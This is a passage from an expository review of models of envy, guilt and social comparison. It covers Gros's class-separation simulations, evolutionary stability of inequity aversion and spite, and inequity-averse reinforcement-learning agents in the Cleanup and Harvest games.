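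The upper class keeps shrinking as ε grows, and when ε is above about 2.2, usually only one member is left. Gros calls this "monarchy". He also looked for "communism", in which all agents play the same mixed strategy, but it was never stable, even when he started the agents in that state with random deviations of 1%. This may be because the logarithm in the comparison term is zero when all rewards are equal, so comparison has no effect, but as soon as one agent gets slightly ahead, it gains by concentrating on fewer options.

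### Why rewards equalise within each class

Members of the lower class all get the same reward because they play the same strategy. Surprisingly, the way the lower class spreads itself over the options also equalizes rewards within the upper class, whose members occupy options of different quality.

A lower-class agent's probabilities stop changing only when all the options it uses pay the same, and that common payoff is its reward, R_L. Now consider an option that no upper-class agent occupies, and let p be the probability with which each of the M_L lower-class agents picks it. An upper-class agent that tried this option would get v − κM_L p, with no comparison term because its own probability of picking the option is zero. A lower-class agent has one competitor fewer there, since it doesn't compete with itself, but it also bears the comparison term. Its payoff is higher than the upper-class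 agent's by

$$p\left[\kappa + \varepsilon \log\!\left(\frac{R_L}{\bar R}\right)\right]$$

This difference can't be negative if the lower-class strategy is to be stable. The logarithm is negative, however, so a rising ε pushes the difference down to zero, where it stays. Gros (2020), in *Correction to ‘Self-induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents’*, calls this the "lock-in condition". His original derivation had left it out, and he added it four months later without any change to the results. Setting the bracket to zero gives

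$$R_L = \bar R\, e^{-\kappa/\varepsilon}$$

The lower class's comparison term now has exactly the same effect as one more competitor. A lower-class agent on an option occupied by one upper-class agent therefore gets v − κM_L p − κ. This must again equal R_L, so v − κM_L p, which is the upper-class agent's income on that option, equals R_L + κ. Every upper-class agent thus has the same income, whatever the quality of its option, because the lower class visits better options more often and so cancels their advantage.

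An upper-class agent's reward is its income plus the pleasure of being ahead:

$$R_U = R_L + \kappa + \varepsilon \log\!\left(\frac{R_U}{\bar R}\right)$$

The quality of the option doesn't appear in this equation, so the equation is the same for every member of the upper class. It has two solutions. One is R_L, the lower-class reward, so any agent that does better than the lower class must get the other. In the run with 20 agents and ε = 0.7, the formulas give a reward of 0.42 in the lower class and 1.07 in the upper class, with an average of 0.65. About 0.35 of the upper-class reward is pleasure at being ahead.

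The derivation assumes that all lower-class agents play the same mixed strategy. Once the lock-in condition holds, an agent's payoffs no longer depend on its own probabilities, so the equations determine only how often the lower class as a whole uses each option. The simulations show that its members also behave identically as individuals.

The value function v affects the rewards only through the share of agents in each class. Gros checked this by replacing the curved v with a triangular one and found that the same formulas held. He concludes that a class-separated society would resist political control, since changing what the options are worth would not change the rewards for a given class size. This conclusion is limited, because a policy could still change the class sizes or the penalty for crowding.

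Class separation makes the population poorer. The formulas imply that between ε = 0 and ε = 0.8 the lowest income falls from about 0.58 to 0.42, the average from 0.68 to 0.48 and the highest from 0.87 to 0.72. Further increases in ε hardly change the income of either class, since the gap between them stays close to κ, but they lower the average by moving agents from the upper class to the lower. The population becomes poorer because its agents coordinate badly. When every agent has a pure strategy, each loses 0.21 on average to crowding. When nearly all of them randomise over the same options, they choose the same option much more often, and the average loss rises to about 0.47.

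### Comparing incomes instead of rewards

In the 2020 model, an agent's reward depends on the other agents' rewards, which include how they feel about their own position. Gros (2022), in *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies*, considers this less realistic because people can observe what others earn more easily than how satisfied they are. The definition is also circular, since R appears on both sides of the equation for R_U. In the run with 100 agents and ε = 0.8, an upper-class income of 0.72 is consistent with a reward of either 1.37 or 0.42.

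The 2022 model avoids both problems by comparing incomes:

$$R_i^a = I_i^a + \varepsilon\, p_i^a \log\!\left(\frac{I^a}{\bar I}\right), \qquad I_i^a = v_i\Big(1 - \kappa \sum_{b\neq a} p_i^b\Big)$$

Here I is income and Ī is its average. Crowding now takes away a share of an option's value instead of a fixed amount. Gros sets κ = 0.5, so two agents who always pick the same option each get half its value. The options range in value from 1 to 4.

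This version produces three classes. Middle-class agents share the most valuable options in pairs. Each upper-class agent has an option that it shares only with lower-class agents, who again randomise. Gros's slides for *Envy-induced collective strategy condensation* give the numbers for 100 agents.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on an option | 50 | 15 |
| Sharing an option with one other agent | 42 | 46 |
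| Mixed strategy | 8, all different | 39, all the same |
| Different strategies in use | 79 | 39 |

At ε = 1, the eight mixed strategies cover about three options each, and incomes form a continuous range with no clear groups. At ε = 4, the single mixed strategy covers 62 options, and a wide gap separates the lower class's incomes from everyone else's.

The transition takes place between about ε = 1.5 and ε = 2.5. In runs with 200 agents, the average mixed strategy grew from 3 options at ε = 1.5 to 24 at ε = 2. Strategies merge less completely than in the first model. At ε = 4 there were still 2.9 different mixed strategies on average, though they led to very similar incomes, and the average fell to one only at ε = 6.

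As in the first model, average income falls once the classes form. Average reward rises slightly, from 1.86 at ε = 0 to 2.11 at ε = 7. This result depends on how the formula treats agents who do badly, so it is weak evidence that the pleasure of doing well makes up for the lost income. Suppose an agent with ε = 4 earns 1.06 when the average is 1.53. Comparison would lower its reward by about 1.5 if it always picked the same option, but lowers it by only about 0.02 if it spreads its choices evenly over 62 options. So comparison barely lowers the reward of the poorest agents, and the average reward mainly reflects what those at the top gain from comparison.

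For the same reason, the poorest members of the middle class are no more satisfied than members of the lower class, although they earn much more. They play pure strategies, so they feel the full effect of being below the average.

### How much depends on the comparison term

Unlike Fehr–Schmidt players, Gros's agents gain from being ahead, and they lose less from being behind when they randomise more. Gros justifies the second feature by arguing that satisfied people keep doing what they are doing while dissatisfied people look for something else. This is plausible as a description of learning, but it means that poorer agents' tendency to randomise is built into the utility function rather than resulting from a dislike of being poor.

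The result can be very different with Fehr–Schmidt players. Suppose Ann and Bob choose between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0.6, and each loses 0.5 if they pick the same one. If they care only about money, one takes the better option and the other takes the worse one, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 from sharing. If Bob's envy parameter α is 1.2, being left with the worse option is worth only 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.12 to him, so he prefers to share the better one. He has the same preference for any α above 0.25. When both players are this envious, both pick the better option and their combined income falls from 1.6 to 1.

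Comparison again reduces the variety of strategies and makes the players poorer, but it leaves them equal instead of dividing them into classes. The effect should weaken in large groups because Fehr and Schmidt average the comparison over all other players, so spoiling one richer player's option does little to relieve anyone's envy.

Gros also tested a version of his model in which agents who share an option divide its value equally, however many there are, and the results changed only in detail. He also gave agents levels of ε spread evenly between 0 and 8. In a run with 400 agents, 171 of them, all with fairly high levels of ε, formed a lower class with almost identical strategies and incomes between 1.058 and 1.067.

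He also shows that when income differences are small, comparing an agent with each other agent separately is approximately the same as comparing it with the average. The differences between classes are not small, but the two methods remain close if the comparison uses logarithms. Averaging the separate comparisons is then equivalent to comparing the agent's income with the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean. In all of these checks, the agent's own probability stays in the comparison term, which makes unsuccessful agents randomise.

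The states that Gros finds are also not quite Nash equilibria. He tested them with small random disturbances and calls them "local" equilibria, meaning that agents do worse if they change their strategies slightly, whereas a Nash equilibrium also rules out gains from large changes. Even the claim about small changes is only approximately true. The updating rule stops when all the options an agent uses pay the same. In an ordinary game any best reply has this property, but here an option's payoff depends on how often the agent itself picks it. An agent that allowed for this would spread its choices a little more evenly. In the 2020 model with 100 agents, it would gain less than a thousandth of a point by doing so, so the discrepancy affects whether the states meet the definition more than it affects the results.

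### Evidence from people

Gros uses the ultimatum game to estimate whether real people compare strongly enough for classes to form. A responder who is offered a share s gets s + ε log(2s) from accepting and nothing from refusing. If the lowest acceptable offer is 40%, ε is about 1.75. The options in his 2022 model differ in value by up to 3, so he multiplies by three and gets about 5.25, well above the transition. He calls this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

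The estimate is very sensitive to the lowest acceptable offer. Gros bases his figure on the observation that offers below 40% are rare, but the offers proposers make don't show the least that responders would accept. In the experiments that Fehr and Charness review, the average offer is roughly 40%. The same calculation gives an ε of about 1.8, within the transition, if the lowest acceptable offer is 30%, and about 0.65, well below the transition, if it is 20%. The ultimatum game also can't test the most important part of the formula, because Gros assumes that the responder doesn't randomise.

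Data on actual incomes do not support the prediction. Gros notes that real income distributions have no clear gaps, whereas his model has wide ones after the transition. Differences between people could blur the boundaries, but different levels of ε did not remove the gap in his simulations. In 2020 he thought that Western societies had probably not reached the transition, if the model applies to them at all. In 2022 he suggested that human societies may already be past it, but the lack of gaps fits his earlier view better.

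Other researchers do not seem to have tested the result. The economics database IDEAS lists only one work that cites *Collective strategy condensation* (Gros, 2021), Gros's own 2022 paper, and none that cites *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies*, though it may miss citations in physics. Gros argues that classes form whenever options differ in value, competition reduces payoffs and people care about their relative success. If so, the result should be easy to reproduce with other formulas. In a fairly simple laboratory test, subjects could choose repeatedly among options that lose value when crowded, and the experimenter could show only some groups the average earnings. Gros's model predicts that subjects below the average would randomise more in the groups that see it.

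*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) studies crowding games in which each player maximises a weighted sum of everybody's payoffs. It identifies which weights guarantee an equilibrium in pure strategies, but doesn't examine whether classes form. The closest parallel may be a 2017 model by Immorlica and co-authors, which Gros cites because it may also produce distinct classes. According to *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), players in that model lose utility when their neighbours in a network take a higher costly action than they do. This is pure envy, but the players compare actions rather than incomes, and only with their neighbours.

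Comparison can also lead people to imitate each other. Clark and Oswald (1998), in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, show that people who care about their relative position may find it rational to copy others, even if they would like to be different. The key condition is that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead pleases, which Dijk (2017), in *For whom does social comparison induce risk-taking?*, describes as stronger social loss aversion than social gain seeking. Fehr–Schmidt players meet this condition. The envious managers in Santos-Pinto's model, who prefer to match their rival's output, are an example.

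Imitation can make behaviour uniform even when nobody compares payoffs. In *Imitation versus serendipity in ranking dynamics*, De Domenico, Caccioli and colleagues (2024) simulated 250 agents with 100 possible actions. An action's payoff rises with the agent's ability at it and with its popularity. Agents are more likely to stay with an action when its payoff is higher, and those that switch either pick an action at random or follow the crowd. When the probability of a random pick is below a critical level, all the agents end up on a single action and payoffs are very unequal, although no agent cares what the others earn. Imitation could therefore produce a population in which most people do the same thing and a few do much better. To attribute this pattern to comparison, a researcher would need to show that behaviour changes when people learn how much others earn.

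## Evolutionary models: whether envy and fairness survive selection

Gros assumes that agents care about relative success and studies how they then behave. Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether such a preference would survive. Envy makes people give up money to hurt others, and guilt makes them pass up chances to earn more, so we might expect selfish people to outcompete those who feel either.

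### How a costly preference can pay

Most of these models use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* describes it as a game with two sets of payoffs. Players choose whatever maximises their utility, which includes any envy or guilt, but only their material payoffs determine how fast their type spreads. Types may spread biologically, through children who inherit their parents' preferences, or culturally, through people who imitate those who do well.

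Envy can increase a responder's earnings in the ultimatum game. Suppose the players are dividing 10 dollars and the responder's envy parameter α is 0.75, so she refuses anything under 3 dollars. A selfish proposer who knows this offers her 3 dollars, but he would offer a selfish responder almost nothing. The envious responder earns more and never has to refuse an offer.

An envious responder loses this advantage and never earns more than a selfish one if proposers can't tell the two types apart. When fewer than 30% of responders are envious, a proposer does best to offer everybody next to nothing and put up with some refusals. Envious responders then earn nothing, and selfish ones earn slightly more. Above 30%, he offers everybody 3 dollars to avoid refusals, so both types earn the same.

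The game also matters. Suppose two players choose actions x₁ and x₂, and the first player's material payoff is

$$\pi_1 = x_1\,(1 + k\,x_2 - x_1)$$

with the mirror image for the second. If k is positive, each player's action benefits the other, and if k is negative, it harms the other. At k = −1 this is the duopoly in which two firms choose quantities and the price is 1 minus total output. Each player maximises her own material payoff plus a times the other's, and each can see the other's a. A positive a is altruism, and a negative a is rivalry with λ = −a.

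To find the value of a that evolution favours, suppose both players have the same a and choose the same action x, and one of them raises x₁ by a small unit. This costs her akx directly, because her concern for the other has already moved her away from the action that would earn her most. The other player responds by changing x₂ by k(1 + a)/2, and each unit of that change is worth kx to her. The cost and the benefit balance when

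$$a = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

At k = 0.5 the favoured value is a = 1/3, and at k = −1 it is −1/3. Published results follow the same pattern. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reports that Bester and Güth found altruism stable when players' actions benefit each other. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* finds that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. An early version of Bester and Güth's work, *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994), concluded that the outcome depends on whether actions are strategic complements, where one player doing more makes the other want to do more, or substitutes, where it makes the other want to do less.

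The table shows what a manager earns in the duopoly when each manager knows the other's type.

| Manager's own type | Rival firm's manager is selfish | Rival firm's manager has λ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| Rivalrous (λ = 1/3) | 0.120 | 0.094 |

A selfish manager expects a rivalrous opponent to produce a lot, so he cuts his own output from 0.33 to 0.30. This makes rivalry profitable against either type, and rivalrous managers take over. Each then earns 0.094, less than the 0.111 that selfish managers earn against each other. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in preferences, although the managers don't choose their preferences.

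If the selfish manager can't see that his competitor is rivalrous, he keeps producing 0.33. The competitor then earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 she would earn by being selfish. Possajennikov reaches the same conclusion in his model, where only selfish preferences are stable under incomplete information.

### Dilemmas, distribution and the mix of games

In a prisoner's dilemma between players who know each other's preferences, guilt does not reduce a player's earnings. Two inequity-averse players with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5 can cooperate in a single round of the running example and earn 6 points each. When one of them meets a selfish player, both defect and earn 3. Selfish players therefore never earn more than 3, and the inequity-averse type spreads.

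If players can't recognise each other, inequity-averse players cooperate only when they make up at least 15/16 of the population. Selfish players then earn 10 from each cooperator, so their share of the population grows. Once inequity-averse players fall below 15/16, they stop cooperating and everybody earns 3. Selection then stops acting against guilt, which no longer affects anyone's behaviour.

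People who dislike being ahead do worse in problems of distribution. A dictator with β above 0.5 gives away half of her 10 dollars, while a selfish dictator keeps it all. Her guilt can't earn her anything even if everybody knows about it, because the recipient has no decision to make. Müller, in *The evolution of inequality aversion in a simplified game of life*, finds that inequality-averse players have an advantage in a dilemma but a disadvantage in a distribution problem that favours them. He combines the two with a coordination problem, on the grounds that people face all three in life and carry the same preferences from one to another.

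*Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* also combines two games that, studied separately, have opposite implications for inequality aversion. It finds that people's motives can permanently differ from those that would earn them the most, depending partly on the type of inequality aversion. A model with only one game can therefore be misleading about whether a preference would survive.

### Altruists and envious players in contests

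In a contest, altruism and envy can support each other even when players can't see each other's types. Konrad (2004), in *Altruism and envy in contests*, models two players competing for a prize worth B. The player who makes more effort wins, and each player's effort reduces their own payoff, win or lose. An altruist gains utility aB when her opponent wins, so she acts as if the prize were worth (1 − a)B. An envious player loses utility bB when his opponent wins, so he acts as if it were worth (1 + b)B.

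Suppose B = 10, a = b = 0.5, and half the population is altruistic. Altruists choose an effort at random between 0 and 2.5, and envious players choose one between 2.5 and 10. An altruist wins a quarter of her contests and spends 1.25 on average, so she earns 1.25. An envious player wins three quarters of his and spends 6.25 on average, so he also earns 1.25. In a population of selfish players, the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth on average, so everybody earns zero on average.

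The general formulas for the material payoffs, where c is the share of altruists, are

$$\pi_A = \frac{c\,aB}{2}, \qquad \pi_E = c\,aB - \frac{(1-c)\,bB}{2}$$

Envious players earn more when nearly everybody is an altruist, because they give up little to win the prize, while altruists earn more when nearly everybody is envious, because they stay out of fights in which players lose a lot. The population settles where the two groups' payoffs are equal, at c = b/(a + b). Stronger envy therefore leads to a larger share of altruists. Unlike Gros's classes, which form among identical agents, these two groups have different preferences, and each earns more because the other exists.

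This balance holds only while there are no selfish players. In the example, a selfish newcomer can make an effort just above 2.5, beat every altruist and earn about 2.5, twice what the others earn. Konrad acknowledges that selfish players can invade, which agrees with Possajennikov's finding for hidden preferences. Konrad's model explains why envy and altruism might coexist, but not why either would survive competition from selfish players.

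### Why small populations reward harm to rivals

So far a type's success has depended on how its material payoff compares with the average in a very large population. In a small population, a player can noticeably raise her share of the next generation by lowering somebody else's payoff. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton described how evolution can then favour behaviour that lowers one's own payoff but lowers a competitor's more, which biologists call Hamiltonian spite.

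Chalub and Souza (2025) give a numerical example in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*. Each entry is the row player's payoff.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays A | 2 | 5 |
| Plays B | 4 | 8 |

B gives a higher payoff than A whatever the partner does, so mutual B is the only Nash equilibrium. If one player switches from mutual B to A, her payoff falls from 8 to 5 and her partner's falls from 8 to 4. Chalub and Souza call A "insuperable" because no opponent can earn more than the player who uses it.

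Now suppose these two players are the whole population. In each step, one dies at random and one reproduces, with a probability proportional to payoff. The A-player's descendants take over with probability 5/(5 + 4) = 5/9, although a player who wants a high payoff does better with B. Adding a third player reverses A's advantage. If one A-player and two B-players each play everybody else once, A earns 5 + 5 = 10 and each B-player earns 4 + 8 = 12. With two A-players and one B-player, each A-player earns 7 and the B-player earns 8.

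The reversal happens because harming one rival also benefits everyone else. In a population of N, a player who gives up c to reduce one rival's payoff by d gains relative to the others' average only if d/(N − 1) is larger than c. With c = 3 and d = 4, N has to be below 2.3. Spite can survive in larger populations when c is smaller. Chalub and Souza simulate a game in which each of two players either fights for a prize worth 3 or gives way. If both fight, their combined payoff falls by 10. A lone fighter is more likely to take over than it would be by chance in populations of up to about 13, and less likely in larger ones.

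In some games, one player's choice can harm the whole population. Suppose each member of a group of four can put 1 dollar into a common fund, which an experimenter multiplies by six and divides equally. Each dollar returns 1.50 dollars to the contributor, so money-maximisers do best by contributing. Somebody who doesn't contribute still ends up 1 dollar ahead of everybody who does. If the four are the entire population, selection favours the player who doesn't contribute, even though that choice leaves everyone with less money.

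Envy can also survive in the ultimatum game when groups are small, even when proposers can't recognise it. Huck and Oechssler (1998) prove that a preference for punishing unfair offers succeeds in anonymous play if people interact in small groups, and that players then almost always split the money equally. They add that proposers offer half because of what responders might do, not out of true fairness.

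Chalub and Souza's simulation of the ultimatum game gives a similar result in a population of about 42,000. Two players meet at random, and whoever earns less adopts the other's strategy. Only players who offer at most half and demand at least half survive. Each player is compared only with the other, so refusing a low offer keeps the responder from falling behind the proposer, even though both lose money. The survivors behave as if they were extremely envious but felt no guilt, and in many of their meetings neither player earns anything. Real people usually offer somewhat less than half, which lies between this outcome and the almost worthless offers of selfish proposers. This supports the model only weakly, because ordinary inequity aversion also predicts offers in this range.

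Spite can also spread in large populations if players treat their own kind differently. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) study a one-shot ultimatum game in which everybody plays both roles. Each player offers 50% or 10% of the money and demands 50% or 10%. A spiteful player offers 10% but demands 50%, so two spiteful players normally earn nothing from each other. Some players are also prejudiced, meaning that they offer more to each other and demand less from each other, and do the opposite with everybody else.

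If prejudice changes offers and demands by e, two spiteful, prejudiced players offer each other 0.1 + e and demand 0.5 − e, so they can make a deal once e reaches 0.2. The share of spiteful players then jumps, reaching about half in a population of 100 under strong selection. This share rises with population size, whereas Hamiltonian spite fades as the population grows. Spiteful, prejudiced players do well because they make deals with each other while being hostile to outsiders. When Patra and colleagues kept the hostility but removed the favouritism, the jump disappeared.

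Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, also find that altruism within a group and spite towards the other can be stable together in a model of conflict between two groups.

### Learning to cooperate with a selfish partner

Repeated play gives people another way to benefit from unselfish preferences, because a partner who can't see those preferences can still learn how they behave. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of learners who play a long repeated game (δ = 0.999) and then revise their strategies. A strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. In each learning step, a learner considers a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if it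 would raise its own payoff.

The alternative is "fairness-mediated team learning". When the two players' payoffs are close, the learner usually adopts changes that raise their sum. When the payoffs are far apart, it gives more weight to changes that narrow the gap. It compares average payoffs over the whole game, not round by round, and treats being ahead and being behind the same way.

In the main example, cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2. Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner was fair, most pairs ended up cooperating. If both start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner looks for a larger total and starts to cooperate occasionally. It may then find by chance a strategy that rewards the partner for cooperating, and the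 selfish learner starts to cooperate because doing so now raises its own payoff.

The fair learner also learns to take turns. With R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, two players average 4 points each per round if they take turns exploiting each other, and 3 if they always cooperate. Two selfish learners typically fail to cooperate at all, while a pair with one fair learner usually takes turns. A learner that compared payoffs round by round would see a 10-point gap in every round of turn-taking and might not accept it.

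McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete, with the more profitable one spreading. When learners have had fewer than about 20 steps to adjust, selfish learning wins, because fair learners lose points by cooperating early. After about 60 steps, the fair rule does better whatever the mix of learners, and it takes over even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first. Selfish learning can still survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the largest total but divide it unequally. Selection in the model depends on a rule's average payoff, so dividing the same total more fairly gives no advantage.

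Other results from McAvoy and colleagues are less encouraging for inequity aversion. They also tested learners that cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or about both fairness and their own payoff. Those that cared only about fairness reached equal but low payoffs, and selfish partners exploited those that cared only about the total. Learners that combined fairness with self-interest, the combination closest to Fehr–Schmidt preferences, did about as well as selfish ones. A dislike of inequality gives players no reason to leave mutual defection, because their payoffs there are already equal.

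Bargaining differs because disagreement wastes money and an equal split avoids that waste. In Torsell's model, two players divide 10 units in each of 50 rounds. Each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. Fair players have α = β = 0.25 and compare payoffs round by round. Players don't know their partner's type. They start with random expectations and learn from their partner's past demands. The table shows average total earnings in material units.

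| Player | With a selfish partner | With a fair partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair | 236 | 234 |

Fair players earn more with either partner, so they take over. Two fair players reach a stable division after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players, and so waste less. When a fair player meets a selfish one, they settle on an equal split in 90% of runs. The fair player gets the larger share in another 7%, and the selfish player in 2%.

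Envy explains why the fair player earns more than the selfish one. Suppose a player is sure her partner will demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player gives in and demands 2.5 once she thinks 7.5 is more than 50% likely. A fair player finds a small share less attractive, so she holds out until she thinks 7.5 is more than 71% likely. Her partner often gives in first, even though the fair player would have preferred an equal split. The advantage is small, and it shrinks when the unequal shares are 4 and 6. In some pairings, the fair player then earns about the same as the selfish player.

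A dislike of inequality can also help cooperators choose partners. *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Ahmed and Karlapalem, 2014) simulated agents that always cooperate or always defect. Both types avoid partners whose total earnings differ from their own. Defectors earn more than the cooperators they exploit, so those cooperators come to prefer each other as partners. In a population of 250, this kept the share of cooperators above 75% for long periods. But once almost everybody cooperates, tolerant agents find more partners and earn more, so aversion to inequality fades and defectors return. In one run, the average sensitivity to inequality fell from 4.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the share of cooperators fell from 84% to 8%. Cooperation disappeared when its cost was at least half its benefit.

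Some evidence suggests that people learn as the fair learners do. McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a generous or an extortionate computer program, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Subjects would have earned most by always cooperating with either program, but doing so with the extortionate one would have left them far behind their opponent. About 31% of choices were cooperative in the first three rounds. By the last three, subjects cooperated 85% of the time against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one.

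The second group gave up money rather than help an opponent get further ahead, which fits envy. They may also have been holding out, hoping to teach a greedy person to share. When experimenters told subjects in advance that they were playing a computer, the difference between the two programs disappeared. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because people have less reason to envy a program or to try to teach it a lesson.

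### When patience makes offers less fair

Repetition doesn't always favour fairness. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) models strategies instead of preferences. In each round, an offerer offers either half the money or a small share l, and an accepter demands either half or l. Some players always make the same move, while others, called compliers, start with half and then copy the other player's last move.

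Suppose an offerer who always offers l = 0.05 meets a complier accepter. She refuses in the first round but then lowers her demand to match his offer. He earns nothing once and 0.95 in every later round, while a fair offerer earns 0.5 in every round. Being unfair pays when

$$\delta > \frac{1 - 0.5}{1 - l} = \frac{0.5}{0.95} \approx 0.53$$

A more patient offerer is harder to deter here, because the punishment lasts one round and the reward for enduring it lasts for the rest of the game. Patience usually helps cooperation by making punishment matter more. In simulations with strong selection, equal splits become less common as δ rises and as the population grows.

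An accepter who always demands half removes this temptation. At any δ, she and a complier offerer can together resist invasion by players who always offer and demand the small share. A Fehr–Schmidt responder behaves like her in a single round only if α is very large. But if some accepters demand only the small share, complier offerers learn to offer only that, and none of the fair pairs that Mandal and colleagues study, including this one, is stable against such a combination.

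## Simulations with learning agents that dislike inequality

The learners in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations only had to adjust a few probabilities of cooperating. People who share a fishery or an irrigation canal face a harder task, because they have to discover which actions help the group, and the benefits may arrive much later. Computer scientists study such problems with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that brought more reward.

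Agents that care only about their own reward do badly in intertemporal social dilemmas. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested whether Fehr–Schmidt preferences would help in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Later work on inequity-averse learning agents builds on their model.

### Two games about apples

In both games, five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate river. Once waste covers 40% of the water, no apples grow at all. The game starts in that state, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the river, which earns no points.

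In Harvest nobody has to work, but apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot with three or more apples close by takes 20 steps on average to grow a new one. With one apple close by it takes 200 steps, and with none it stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step game. In both games an agent can also fine another, in which case it loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

Selfish agents leave the river dirty in Cleanup and strip the orchard in Harvest, partly because they are tempted to free-ride. They also face the credit-assignment problem: an agent that learns by trial and error has trouble connecting an action to its delayed effects. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its reward at once, but the loss comes much later, falls on all five agents and is mixed up with the effects of everything else they did.

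### Comparing payoffs earned at different times

Comparing rewards separately at each step would make little sense here, because two agents who eat equally many apples rarely eat them at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues instead use a kind of running average, in which older rewards fade:

$$e_j(t) = m\, e_j(t-1) + r_j(t)$$

Here r is agent j's reward at step t, and m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old value that carries over. With m = 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it and about 0.35 ten steps later. At each step, an agent's utility is its own reward minus the Fehr–Schmidt losses from envy and guilt. These losses are calculated from the agents' running averages e instead of their payoffs. All agents can see these averages.

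With m = 0, agents compare payoffs round by round. As m approaches 1, they compare everything they have earned so far. But unlike players who compare totals once, at the end of a game, they are penalised for a gap at every step until it fades. Ignoring discounting, a one-apple lead over everybody else brings a total penalty of β(1 + m + m² + …) = β/(1 − m), which is 10β at m = 0.9. The values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, α = 5 and β = 0.05, therefore can't be compared directly with estimates from one-shot games.

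### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

In Cleanup, when all five agents felt guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more than selfish agents did. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents brought only a small improvement. Envy brought a much larger one, even when only one of the five agents was envious.

A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its lead by cleaning, because that makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, an envious agent uses fines. If an agent with α = 5 is level with three others and trails the fourth, fining the fourth raises its utility, counting only the current step, when the fourth's lead is above 3.8 points. Agents that overharvest get ahead quickly, so they are fined and learn to hold back. In Cleanup, a fine can punish an agent for eating, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

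This also explains why the two games require such different numbers of inequity-averse agents. One envious agent can fine four others, but one guilty agent can't make the others clean, and they eat the apples that its work produces. Guilt worked in Cleanup only if nearly the whole group felt it, much as both players need to feel it in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Envy also has a drawback, because each fine destroys 51 points, and Hughes and colleagues report that the envious groups in Harvest lost huge amounts to fines.

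### Why timing matters

Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt and envy help because they give agents early feedback. A guilty agent's reward falls as soon as it gets ahead, and an envious agent fines others while they are overharvesting. Neither the guilty agent nor the fined agents have to learn the connection between taking apples now and an empty orchard much later.

To test this, the researchers delayed the signal. Late guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and late envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a delay changes when an agent feels guilt or envy but not how strongly.

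They also offer a short calculation. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d, a cooperator earns the smaller amount c, and a share s of a large group cooperates. A guilty defector's utility is then

$$d - \beta\,(d-c)\,s$$

so cooperating is better only if βs is above 1, which can't happen when β is below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt assume. The calculation leaves out the running average, however. Since an agent suffers repeatedly from the same lead, the number that matters is closer to β/(1 − m), which is above 1 for β = 0.05 if m is above 0.95. If it is 1.5, two thirds of the group have to cooperate before guilt makes cooperation worthwhile. That fits the finding that a few guilty agents are not enough.

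### Later tests

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained Hughes and colleagues' agent with a different learning algorithm. They compared it with selfish agents and altruistic ones, which gain utility when the others do well. The table shows average points per game over eight training runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

| Agents | Cleanup: group total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: group total |
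|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Inequity-averse | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Altruistic | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Inequity-averse, looking ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |

The Cleanup result held up, at least in small groups. With three agents, the inequity-averse group earned 820 and the selfish group 373. With seven, the totals were 345 and 313, which varied too much between runs to tell apart. The best settings for both group sizes had no envy, which agrees with the original finding that only guilt helps in Cleanup.

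The Harvest result did not hold up. One run at about −15,500 and seven near zero would produce the reported average of −1,935 and its margin of error of 4,576. If that is what happened, the inequity-averse agents did worse than selfish ones even in the runs near zero. Mohamed and colleagues report that these agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. All seven agents had the same preferences, so the experiment doesn't test whether a single envious agent can protect the orchard from selfish ones. But it suggests that a group whose members all police each other can end up poorer than a group with no policing.

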